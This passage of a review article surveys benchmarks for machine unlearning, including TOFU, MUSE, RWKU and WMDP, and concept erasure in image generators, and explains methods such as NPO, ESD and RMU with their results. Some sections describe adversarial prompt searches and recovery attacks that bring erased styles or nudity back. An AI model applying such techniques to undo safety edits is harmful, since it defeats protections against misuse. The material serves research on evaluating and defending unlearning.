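But a model that produces gibberish can pass too, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, and its truth ratios can then look like those of a model that never learned the facts. TOFU therefore also reports model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three scores on each of the three sets of questions that the model should still pass. A single score near zero pulls the mean down to nearly zero.

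None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well on both measures. On the 1% task, Llama-2 stayed usable, but its forget quality never rose above 0.01. On the larger tasks, the models that reached high forget quality had become useless. One of them, asked about an author's future plans, described a series "behind running running running". Unlearning also did more damage to knowledge closer to the target. When the researchers used gradient ascent with a retain loss to remove 5% of the invented authors, scores dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

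Negative preference optimization later improved on these early results. TOFU stayed in use, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models.

### MUSE: novels and news

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the invented biographies with long, real texts. One version uses BBC news articles from after August 2023, too recent for Llama-2 to have seen. The other uses the Harry Potter novels and starts from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data didn't include them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both the texts to forget and the texts to retain, and trained the reference model on the retain texts alone. For the novels, the retain texts are pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the model should forget the books but still know the spells and characters described in the wiki.

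MUSE has six criteria. The first three are what an author or publisher might demand, and the rest matter to the company that runs the model:

- the model should not continue passages in their original wording;
- it should not be able to answer questions about their content;
- nobody should be able to detect that the texts were in its training data;
- it should still answer questions about the retain texts;
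- it should cope with large amounts of text to forget;
- it should cope with one removal request after another.

The distinction between wording and content isn't always clear. One content question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is her line about there being more in the frying pan.

The privacy criterion is the least familiar. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record was in the training data of a diagnostic model. Even if the model reveals nothing from the record, proof that it was there would link the patient to the disease. To test for this, they use the same training-data detector that Shi and colleagues had applied to the WHP model. It measures how familiar a text looks to a model. Their AUC is, in effect, the chance that a random text from the forget set looks *less* familiar than a random text the model has never seen. Privacy leakage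 is then

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained reference) / AUC of retrained reference

For the news articles, the reference had an AUC of 0.47, close to a coin toss. Before unlearning, the AUC was almost zero because the training articles nearly always scored as more familiar than new ones, so the leakage was about −100%. Gradient ascent with a retain loss overshot to +108%, an AUC of about 0.98. The forgotten articles now scored as less familiar than articles the model was not trained on, and an outsider could use this difference to identify them. Lee and colleagues accept leakage between −5% and +5%.

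Each cell in this table gives the news result first and the books result second. Apart from leakage, the scores measure word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. The closeness penalty keeps the model's predictions on the retain texts near those of the original model.

| Method | Wording | Content | Leakage (%) | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 99.8 | 63.9 / 59.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.2 / 66.9 |
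| Retrained reference | 20.8 / 14.3 | 33.1 / 28.9 | 0 / 0 | 55.0 / 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.2 / −25.0 | 0 / 0 |
| … with retain loss | 4.9 / 0 | 31.0 / 0 | 108.1 / −26.5 | 27.3 / 10.7 |
| … with closeness penalty | 27.4 / 16.0 | 50.2 / 21.9 | −96.1 / −40.2 | 44.8 / 37.2 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 24.4 / −24.3 | 0 / 0 |
| … with retain loss | 1.2 / 0 | 54.6 / 0 | 105.8 / −30.8 | 40.5 / 22.8 |
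| … with closeness penalty | 26.9 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 25.0 | −95.8 / −43.5 | 45.4 / 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 / 99.7 | 66.2 / 52.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.8 / 64.7 |
| WHP method | 19.7 / 18.0 | 21.2 / 55.7 | 109.6 / 56.5 | 28.3 / 63.6 |

Most methods could stop the model from reciting the novels, but removing their content without losing the wiki was much harder. Six methods brought knowledge of the books' content down to the reference's level or below, and the best of these scored 44.6 on retained knowledge, compared with 74.5 for the reference. Only plain gradient ascent on news came close to the acceptable range for leakage, and the resulting model couldn't answer anything. The team stopped each run after the first pass in which retained knowledge fell below the reference's level, so under plain gradient ascent and plain NPO it must have fallen from at least that level to zero in a single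 pass.

The WHP method largely stopped the model from reciting the novels but left nearly all of their content intact, much as the trivia questions had suggested for the original WHP model. The two cases are not fully comparable, because Lee and colleagues used only the comparison with a reinforced model, applied it while the model was generating text, and left out the dictionary of replacement names.

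Results also varied with the material. NPO with a retain loss removed all measurable content of the novels but only a little of the news, and it missed the leakage target in opposite directions on the two. Both sets of text are harmless and come from the same testbed, yet a result on one would have poorly predicted the result on the other. The base models also differ, so the texts may not be the only cause.

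For the last two criteria, Lee and colleagues tested only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants on news. Retained knowledge fell as they increased the text to forget from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and it fell again when they split the larger amount into four successive requests. Successive requests are realistic because European privacy law gives a company 30 days to meet each one, so it can't save up a year's requests and process them together.

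### RWKU: famous people and no source texts

For *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, ranked by page views. They give the unlearning method only a name, a short description and the original model, with no texts to forget or retain. They argue that this is closer to practice, because a fact about a celebrity may come from thousands of documents, and handing over private texts again to erase them creates another chance of a leak.

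Most unlearning methods need text to work on, so Jin and colleagues had the model write its own passages about each person. With full fine-tuning, these worked better than Wikipedia passages. On Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, gradient ascent lowered the overall forget score from 51.8 to 21.6 with the model's own passages but only to 42.2 with Wikipedia's. On Llama-3-8B, the two kinds of text produced about the same forgetting, but the model's own passages did less damage to related knowledge. The team suspects that Wikipedia includes a lot of irrelevant detail, while the passages a model writes stay close to what it has memorized.

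RWKU has 13,131 test prompts about the targets. Some are fill-in-the-blank sentences or plain questions, but over half are attacks of nine kinds, such as asking in another language, offering multiple-choice answers, or giving the facts and asking for the name. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-3-8B could answer before unlearning. Another 11,379 prompts test neighbouring knowledge. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

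Here are the main results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over 100 people forgotten one at a time. The last column should stay high and the others should fall.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Attacks | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to pretend | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
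| Training to say "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

After training to say "I do not know", the model refused most questions but could still fill in most of the blanks. Testing it only with questions would have made the unlearning look successful. The instruction to pretend had the lowest forget scores in the table without changing any weights, but it was much less effective on Phi-3, where the overall score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0. Another method trained Llama-3 to prefer made-up descriptions of the target, and the model's score on an unrelated trivia test fell from 53.5 to 25.8. The training seems to have made it more likely to make things up in general.

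Forgetting many people at once was harder still. Gradient ascent began to severely damage Llama-3 when the model had to forget 30 people. NPO could not remove knowledge of such groups while preserving the rest of the model's knowledge. Training the model to refuse was the most stable method.

RWKU has no retrained reference model, so its users can't tell how far above zero the ideal forget score is. They can therefore detect too little forgetting far more easily than too much.

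### Which scores can be trusted?

Dorna and colleagues tested word overlap and 11 other scores on their 60 models, all built on the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Half the models were trained on the facts about 20 authors, sometimes as reworded answers or as biographies. The control models were trained on similar material without those facts, such as the same questions with wrong answers, or biographies of real celebrities. A faithful score should separate the two groups regardless of the format of the training material.

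The truth ratio did this best, scoring 0.95. Several training-data detectors scored 0.92 or 0.93, word overlap scored 0.79, and the probability of a reworded answer scored 0.71. Dorna and colleagues had redefined the truth ratio as the correct answer's share of the combined probability of a correct and a wrong answer, so that higher values mean more knowledge. Their result therefore supports the idea behind TOFU's test but doesn't directly check its p-value.

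They also wanted a low score to stay believable when someone disturbs the model. They took roughly 400 unlearned models, discarded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or had barely forgotten anything by the score in question, and did two things to the rest. One was to train each model briefly on the forgotten answers. If the knowledge is really gone, the model should gain no more from this than the reference does:

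R = (reference's gain) / (unlearned model's gain), with a maximum of 1

If the reference gains 0.2 and the unlearned model 0.4, R is 0.5, and the earlier low score probably understated what the model had retained. The other test was to round the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding adds no information, so if the score rises afterwards, the earlier low score was also misleading.

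Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer has an extraction strength of 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. As a metric, extraction strength scored 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.95 under rounding and 0.68 under retraining. The truth ratio held up under rounding but scored only 0.43 under retraining. The training-data detectors did poorly on both, scoring between 0.40 and 0.61. This is a problem for testbeds that use them to measure privacy, such as MUSE.

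Which unlearning method ranks first depends largely on the same fragile detectors. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% task, first on forgetting, privacy and utility together, then on forgetting and utility alone. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
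| SimNPO (NPO without p₀) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU (disrupts internal activations) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL (lowers the target word's logit) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO (teaches invented alternatives) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL (trains on "I don't know") | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
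| IdkDPO (prefers "I don't know") | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with retain loss) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving out privacy moves GradDiff from last place to first. The reference model, which the methods are supposed to imitate, then scores 0.47, the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores (the paper repeats 0.58 there, which doesn't fit its own numbers). Six of the eight methods score higher than the reference, so this measure rewards methods for forgetting too much.

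The ranking that includes privacy makes more sense, but it has its own bias. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials and picked the best settings by forgetting and utility alone, since a real developer would have no reference for measuring privacy. That favours aggressive settings, which then score badly on privacy. GradDiff might have ranked higher with gentler settings.

### Is briefly taught knowledge easier to erase?

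TOFU and MUSE add the target knowledge through brief fine-tuning at the end of training. Knowledge from pretraining may have appeared in thousands of different contexts, and the model may use it for many other things. *PULSE* (2025), a testbed for models that handle images and text, warns that one kind of knowledge may be harder to unlearn than the other and tests them separately.

The most direct evidence comes from *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, which pairs real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The researchers fine-tuned two image-and-text models on the invented halves, then ran NPO on each half with identical settings. Performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass, while performance on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly in both models.

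The paper also offers a theoretical argument. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target has to fall. Under the paper's assumptions, erasing pretrained knowledge lowers the score on other concepts by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ, K and ε₀ are positive constants and the whole expression is above zero. The first term grows with the square of γ, so thorough forgetting is disproportionately expensive. Erasing fine-tuned knowledge can cost nothing, because one can always go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. That's true, but it wouldn't solve TOFU or MUSE, where the same fine-tuning also taught the model what it has to retain. Going back would delete the 180 other authors as well.

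The evidence is weaker for text-only models. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that ordinary unlearning methods seemed to do better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods designed to edit single facts did better on pretrained knowledge. But the two kinds of knowledge came from different datasets, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports a method that worked on both kinds but does not test which was harder to unlearn. How a model learns a fact may also matter, not just when. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) finds that a fact is harder to remove if the model learned it in the same chunk of text as facts it should keep.

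TOFU and MUSE therefore probably make forgetting look easier than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. The size of this difference is unknown for text models. A fair test would need to compare matched facts in the same language model, some learned throughout pretraining and some added at the end.

### Control or realism

TOFU offers the most control and a reference that takes little compute to produce, but it omits a large part of real unlearning. It supplies the texts to forget and to retain, whereas someone who wants to erase real knowledge must first find the right ones, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge.

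MUSE keeps the reference model and adds long passages of real prose and a test of whether anyone can detect the removal. But it still gives the unlearning method the exact texts to remove, and computing its privacy score requires both a reference model and comparable unseen texts, which a company working on a commercial model may not have.

RWKU gives up the reference model so that it can test the removal of knowledge learned in pretraining. *PreUnlearn* (2026) considers this approach, which WMDP shares, closer to real deployment. That realism depends on researchers following the benchmark's rules. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) left its models unmodified before unlearning, because teaching them about the celebrities first would have added knowledge that did not come from pretraining. *RepSelect* (2026) instead used 801 of the benchmark's own passages as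 texts to forget and removed ten people together. That is a legitimate experiment, but it doesn't test whether a method can work from a name alone.

Maini and colleagues doubted that it makes sense to forget a famous person who appears all over the training data, and saw little privacy value in it. Jin and colleagues wanted such people because every model knows them. They also preferred people to hazardous knowledge because the boundaries are clearer. It is easy to tell whether a question is about Stephen King, for example. RWKU therefore resembles a test on hazardous knowledge in where the knowledge came from, but it leaves out the difficulty of separating ordinary biology from dangerous biology.

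## What does erasing a style test that erasing facts does not?

TOFU, MUSE and RWKU test whether a model has forgotten facts or the wording of particular texts. A style, meaning a manner of writing or painting, is separate from both particular works and facts about the artist. An image generator can draw a motorbike in the style of Van Gogh, who never painted one, and a forger can copy his brushwork without knowing when he was born.

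The prompts that Eldan and Russinovich used to illustrate the WHP model mix all three. One asks who Harry Potter is. Another has the model continue "Ron and Hermione went", much as a passage in the books might. A third asks for a short story "in the style of Harry Potter". The original Llama-2 responded with "The Adventures of a Young Wizard", while the WHP model began "It was a dark and stormy night". The wizard is missing from the second response, but that is a change of subject matter. J.K. Rowling could write about other subjects in the same style, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model lost her style.

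TOFU has a similar gap. *IMU* (2025), a paper on an unlearning method, reproduces a TOFU question about the type of books the invented author Jaime Vasquez writes. The correct answer is true crime, in a "raw, compelling style". A model can forget that description without changing how it writes. Vasquez's books don't exist, so there is no style of his for the model to forget.

### Literary style

There is very little work on erasing a literary style from a language model, and the closest experiments don't separate the style from the texts. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) contains a small example of the difference between erasing a style and erasing a fact. After fine-tuning on Tolkien, a model asked to name the US president answered "'George W. Bush,' said Merry." After unlearning, it gave only the name, dropping the style but keeping the fact. However, the same model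 answered a prompt about hobbits with a long row of exclamation marks, so the unlearning had also damaged its writing.

The fullest study is Scharrenberg and Sun's *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026). They argue that European copyright law can protect an author's expressive choices as well as the exact words, and that existing unlearning tests ignore this. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on questions and answers drawn from historical Dutch literature, with one version in English and one in modern Dutch. Then they used negative preference optimization to unlearn part of the material. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with the source passage and scored the similarity of its writing style, narrative voice, plot and other features from 0 to 1.

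On the forget questions, exact copying fell from almost every answer to none. Scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35. Before fine-tuning, these two scores had averaged 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that traces of the style survived.

That may be true, but the original model received prompts about broad themes, while the other two received questions from the training data. Details in those questions could have made any model's answers more like the source. The scores for plot and characters also fell by similar amounts, so the experiment can't show whether the model lost a style or only the passages that contained it. The clearest result is that the unlearning would have looked completely successful if copied wording had been the only thing tested.

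Style is hard to isolate because it is spread over many features of a text. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on the works of eight authors, then repeated the training with most of the information removed from the texts. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", learned reliable patterns for five authors, and models trained only on parts of speech did so for three. Both did worse than models trained on the full text. A dictionary of replacement terms like the one for Harry Potter would therefore miss much of an author's style.

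One could instead train on pairs of passages that differ only in style. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) includes a prompt for producing such pairs by having a model rewrite a passage in plain English while keeping its meaning and sentence order. But the paper is about steering a model's writing towards particular authors, not removing a style from the weights.

### Steering an image generator away from an artist

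Style erasure is an established task for image generators. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model. It turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. The text prompt influences these predictions, so that a request for a cat produces a picture of one.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs only the name of the artist. The model being edited first produces a partly finished image from that name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in this image twice, once with the name as a prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes, and ESD trains the edited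 model to move in the opposite direction:

target = n₀ − η(n_c − n₀)

Here n₀ is the prediction without a prompt, n_c is the prediction with the artist's name, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one point in the image n₀ is 0.50 and n_c is 0.70. With η at 1, the edited model is trained to predict 0.30 when given the name. This target steers the model away from the style, while a target of 0.50 would train it to respond as if the name weren't there. Gandikota and colleagues train the model with 1,000 of these small updates.

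The subtraction resembles the formula behind the WHP model, but ESD needs no source material. That suits a style, because the model may have learned it from a large and unknown share of its training images. Other methods depend on the target being in one part of the picture. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) found that a method called Receler failed to erase artists' styles. The paper suggests this is because Receler first marks the part of the picture to change, and a style covers the whole picture. A test on objects alone might not have exposed this weakness.

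ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly preserves other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and works whether or not the prompt names the target, but it also removed traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

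A named style is an easier target than nudity because the model can pass the test by no longer responding to the name. Nudity is a closer parallel to hazardous knowledge, since someone can ask for either without naming it.

### UnlearnCanvas: a grid of styles and objects

Early studies of style erasure mostly showed sample pictures in a few artists' styles. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a more systematic testbed, *UnlearnCanvas*. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and horses, and had a photo-editing service render each one in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the resulting images and trained a classifier to recognise the style and the object in a picture.

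After a method has tried to erase a style, the model draws pictures from three groups of prompts. The first group names the erased style and gives the forgetting score, which is the share of pictures that the classifier does not assign to that style. The second group names the other 59 styles and tests how well the model has retained them. For the third group, the classifier checks whether the model can still draw recognisable objects. The test for erasing an object is the same, with styles and objects swapped.

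The table gives average scores in percent for five of the nine methods in the comparison. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Style forgotten | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object forgotten | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE (edits cross-attention by formula) | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
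| FMN (suppresses attention to the target) | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| SalUn (substitutes a random concept) | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SPM (adds a small adapter) | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |

ESD and UCE forgot styles equally well, but UCE also lost the ability to draw about half of the objects. FMN forgot most styles but fewer than half of the objects, so its results on styles would have been a poor predictor of its results on objects.

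Unexpectedly, erasing something usually left the model with less of the other kind of knowledge than of the same kind. This happened in 14 of 18 cases, across the nine methods and two tasks. A test that erased one artist and checked only other artists would have missed much of the harm.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues then tried to erase single combinations, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, while keeping both dogs and Van Gogh. ESD removed the combination 91% of the time, but it preserved other objects in the same style in only 5% of cases and the same object in other styles in 15%. SalUn preserved much more but removed the combination only 42% of the time. This task somewhat resembles removing hazardous knowledge, since ordinary facts can become dangerous when someone combines them.

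The researchers also erased six styles one after another. Some earlier styles began to return as the methods erased later ones, and UCE's average retention dropped from 81% to 29% after the second request. When they used an automated search for hostile prompts, every tested method's forgetting score fell below 60%.

UnlearnCanvas remains in use. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tests erasure on 51 of its styles and all 20 of its objects, and uses a separate set of prompts for nudity.

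### Who decides what counts as a style?

Unlike a question about an invented author, the question of whether a picture is in Van Gogh's style has no correct answer, so researchers usually use a classifier to decide. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained one on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It recognised the style of 85% of the collection's test images, but only 57% of the pictures from a generator trained on the same collection. A style may therefore seem to have been erased when the classifier has simply failed to recognise it.

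The UnlearnCanvas classifier was 98% accurate on the benchmark's artificial styles. That is an improvement, but the test is less realistic because a photo effect is much more uniform than a painter's life's work. Even this classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. After forgetting an object, ESD often drew blurry shapes resembling waves or foliage, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". For most objects this counted as success, but ESD scored poorly at erasing "Sea", perhaps because the pictures still looked like waves.

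Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five works by an artist and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a further image was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for works by similar human artists. After ESD, the model's imitations averaged 1.12.

That is a large reduction, but without a retrained reference nobody can say whether it went too far. Using a larger model as the judge, instead of a human or a classifier, doesn't solve this problem. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses GPT-5 to judge whether an artist's style is still present, but that judgment still requires a decision about where the style ends.

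Judges are also a problem in tests on unsafe images. The NudeNet detector settings in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) count exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualErase* that NudeNet often flagged censored or otherwise inexplicit pictures, and replaced it with a model that handles both images and text. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) also prefers a newer judge, but reports NudeNet's results as well. Nudity counts from different papers may therefore measure different things.

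### Styles and unsafe images compared

To test the erasure of nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The original model produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this by 83%, to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects then fell by 34% instead of 7%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 processor-hours to train on filtered data, still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts.

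ESD brought the style ratings almost to the bottom of the scale but left a sixth of the nudity. The two results use different scales and different versions of the method, so they are only weak evidence that nudity is harder to erase than style. *AEGIS* (2026), which tests one method on nudity, Van Gogh and churches, says that existing methods still struggle with nudity. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier no longer detected the target in either its style test or its explicit nudity test. No other method it compared achieved this on nudity.

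Those figures come from ordinary prompts, and erasure looks less effective in recovery tests. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) averaged results over ten objects and three art styles. After erasure with ESD-x, direct requests produced the erased target 3.6% of the time, but an automated search for a better input raised this to 65.9%. With STEREO, a more robust method, the rate rose from 0% to only 6.3%. However, images of unrelated concepts were recognisable only 53% of the time after STEREO, compared with 71% after ESD-x.

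Xiang and colleagues ran seven recovery tests on models from which Van Gogh's style was supposed to have been erased. Six searched for other prompts or their numerical equivalents, and one, called TINA+, used no text. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a classifier still assigned to Van Gogh.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Worst of six text-based tests | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76 | 96 | 76 |
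| SPM | 42 | 88 | 74 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn (trains against hostile prompts) | 0 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these methods were better at cutting the connection between the prompt and the style than at removing the style. VisualErase instead trains the model on pairs of pictures to turn one into the other, such as a Van Gogh painting into a realistic version of the same scene, with or without a prompt. Its highest recovery rate across all seven tests was 0% for Van Gogh, 0.1% for nudity and 8% for Taylor Swift.

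On these numbers, VisualErase worked about as well on the unsafe target as on the style, and a real person's face was the hardest to remove. But the team used 1,000 training pairs for the style and 109 for nudity, and edited different parts of the model, so the style result alone doesn't show that the same settings would work on nudity. Xiang and colleagues also developed TINA+ themselves, and their Van Gogh comparison has no retrained reference model, so it can't show whether TINA+ only recovers what is already there. Other groups still need to test VisualErase with their own attacks.

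Direct comparisons of recovery are uncommon because many papers test recovery on only one kind of target. *PEAK* (2026), for example, erases nudity, objects and Van Gogh's style but reports recovery tests only for nudity. Much of the evidence also comes from old versions of Stable Diffusion. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), the published version of ESD doesn't work on Stable Diffusion 3, which removes noise on a different schedule.

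Language models have no comparable set of experiments. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) adapts ESD to text in a method called ELM, but it scores the removal of Harry Potter with multiple-choice questions, which test facts about the books rather than their writing style.

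## How is the erasure of hazardous knowledge tested?

Multiple-choice questions are also the usual test for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. By 2024, government institutions and large AI companies were developing such tests but keeping them private, so outside researchers had no common way to measure whether an unlearning method worked. To provide one, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the 3,668 questions of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

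### Questions that are safe to publish

A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Li and colleagues chose what to ask by working through the stages of an attack. The cybersecurity questions, for example, range from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in.

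Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could help people who would misuse it, so the team asked experts to flag sensitive questions and removed them. Biology and chemistry caused the most concern, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped the team check the collection against US export controls. The public questions are therefore a proxy for hazardous knowledge and leave out the questions that the experts considered most sensitive.

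A program compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D and counts the highest as its answer, so a model can't lower its score just by declining to answer, as it could in a conversation. The score measures whether the model can pick out a correct answer, which takes less knowledge than explaining it.

Li and colleagues tried to remove only the biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They offered the chemistry questions only as a way to measure what a model knows, because they weren't sure that the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They also considered biology a better candidate for unlearning than cybersecurity. A model can probably forget the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming less useful for developing medical countermeasures, but people who defend computer systems need most of the same knowledge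 as attackers.

### The texts to forget and retain

Since WMDP targets knowledge from pretraining, Li and colleagues had to find the forget texts themselves. For biology, they collected papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking. They kept only passages that scored 9 or more.

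The biology texts include papers that the question writers used as sources. Li and colleagues wanted methods to work without access to the questions, because real unlearning has to generalise from a limited sample to a whole subject. But a method that is given the source papers has a considerable advantage. A low biology score is good evidence that the method worked on the content of those papers, and weaker evidence that it worked on dangerous papers left out of the texts.

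The team also collected texts on general biology and ordinary programming for the model to retain, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Their method worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts, since similar texts could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. To check what the model had retained, they used MMLU, especially its questions on college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security.

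Researchers still use much of this setup. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, and one of its models is Zephyr-7B, a small chat model from 2023 that Li and colleagues also used. The paper points out that some methods tested on TOFU, such as training a model to say "I don't know", can't be applied to WMDP. These methods train on questions and answers, and WMDP supplies plain documents, so a comparison across the two testbeds has to leave them out.

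### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Whereas gradient ascent and negative preference optimization act on a model's output probabilities, RMU acts on its activations. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers that it passes to the next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model with these losses:

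L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget texts

L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the tokens of the retain texts

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

Here h_new is the list of activations for a token in the model being trained, and h_old is the list for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The squared double bars denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The direction u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1 and fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how large the activations on forget texts should become, and α sets how heavily the retain loss is weighted.

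Suppose, for simplicity, that each list has only two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is then (6, 8). If a word in a biology paper has the activations (1, 2), its forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61. Moving the activations to (5, 7) lowers the loss to 2. For a word in a Wikipedia article that started at (1, 2), the retain loss is zero if the activations stay there, and any movement increases it.

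The target is the same for every word in every forget text. If training reached this target exactly, the name of a virus and the word "the" would have identical activations at that layer, and later layers could not distinguish them. Li and colleagues found that making the activations large was also disruptive, because later layers have difficulty processing them. They only needed to change the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models.

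RMU's formula pushes the model in a random direction, rather than towards the answers of a reference model retrained without the hazardous material. When someone tries to force out a hazardous answer, an RMU model can produce gibberish, whereas a model that never learned the subject would more likely write fluent mistakes. Li and colleagues themselves suggested that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

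### Results on three models

The team compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random responses. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget texts and match them on the retain texts. SSD weakens the weights that matter more for the forget texts than for the retain texts. The team then used RMU on two larger models. In the table, MT-Bench measures conversational ability (higher is better), and the other scores are percentages.

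| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 7.33 | 58.1 |
| … with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| … with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 1.43 | 51.2 |
| … with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 5.48 | 40.7 |
| … with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 7.10 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 7.65 | 72.6 |
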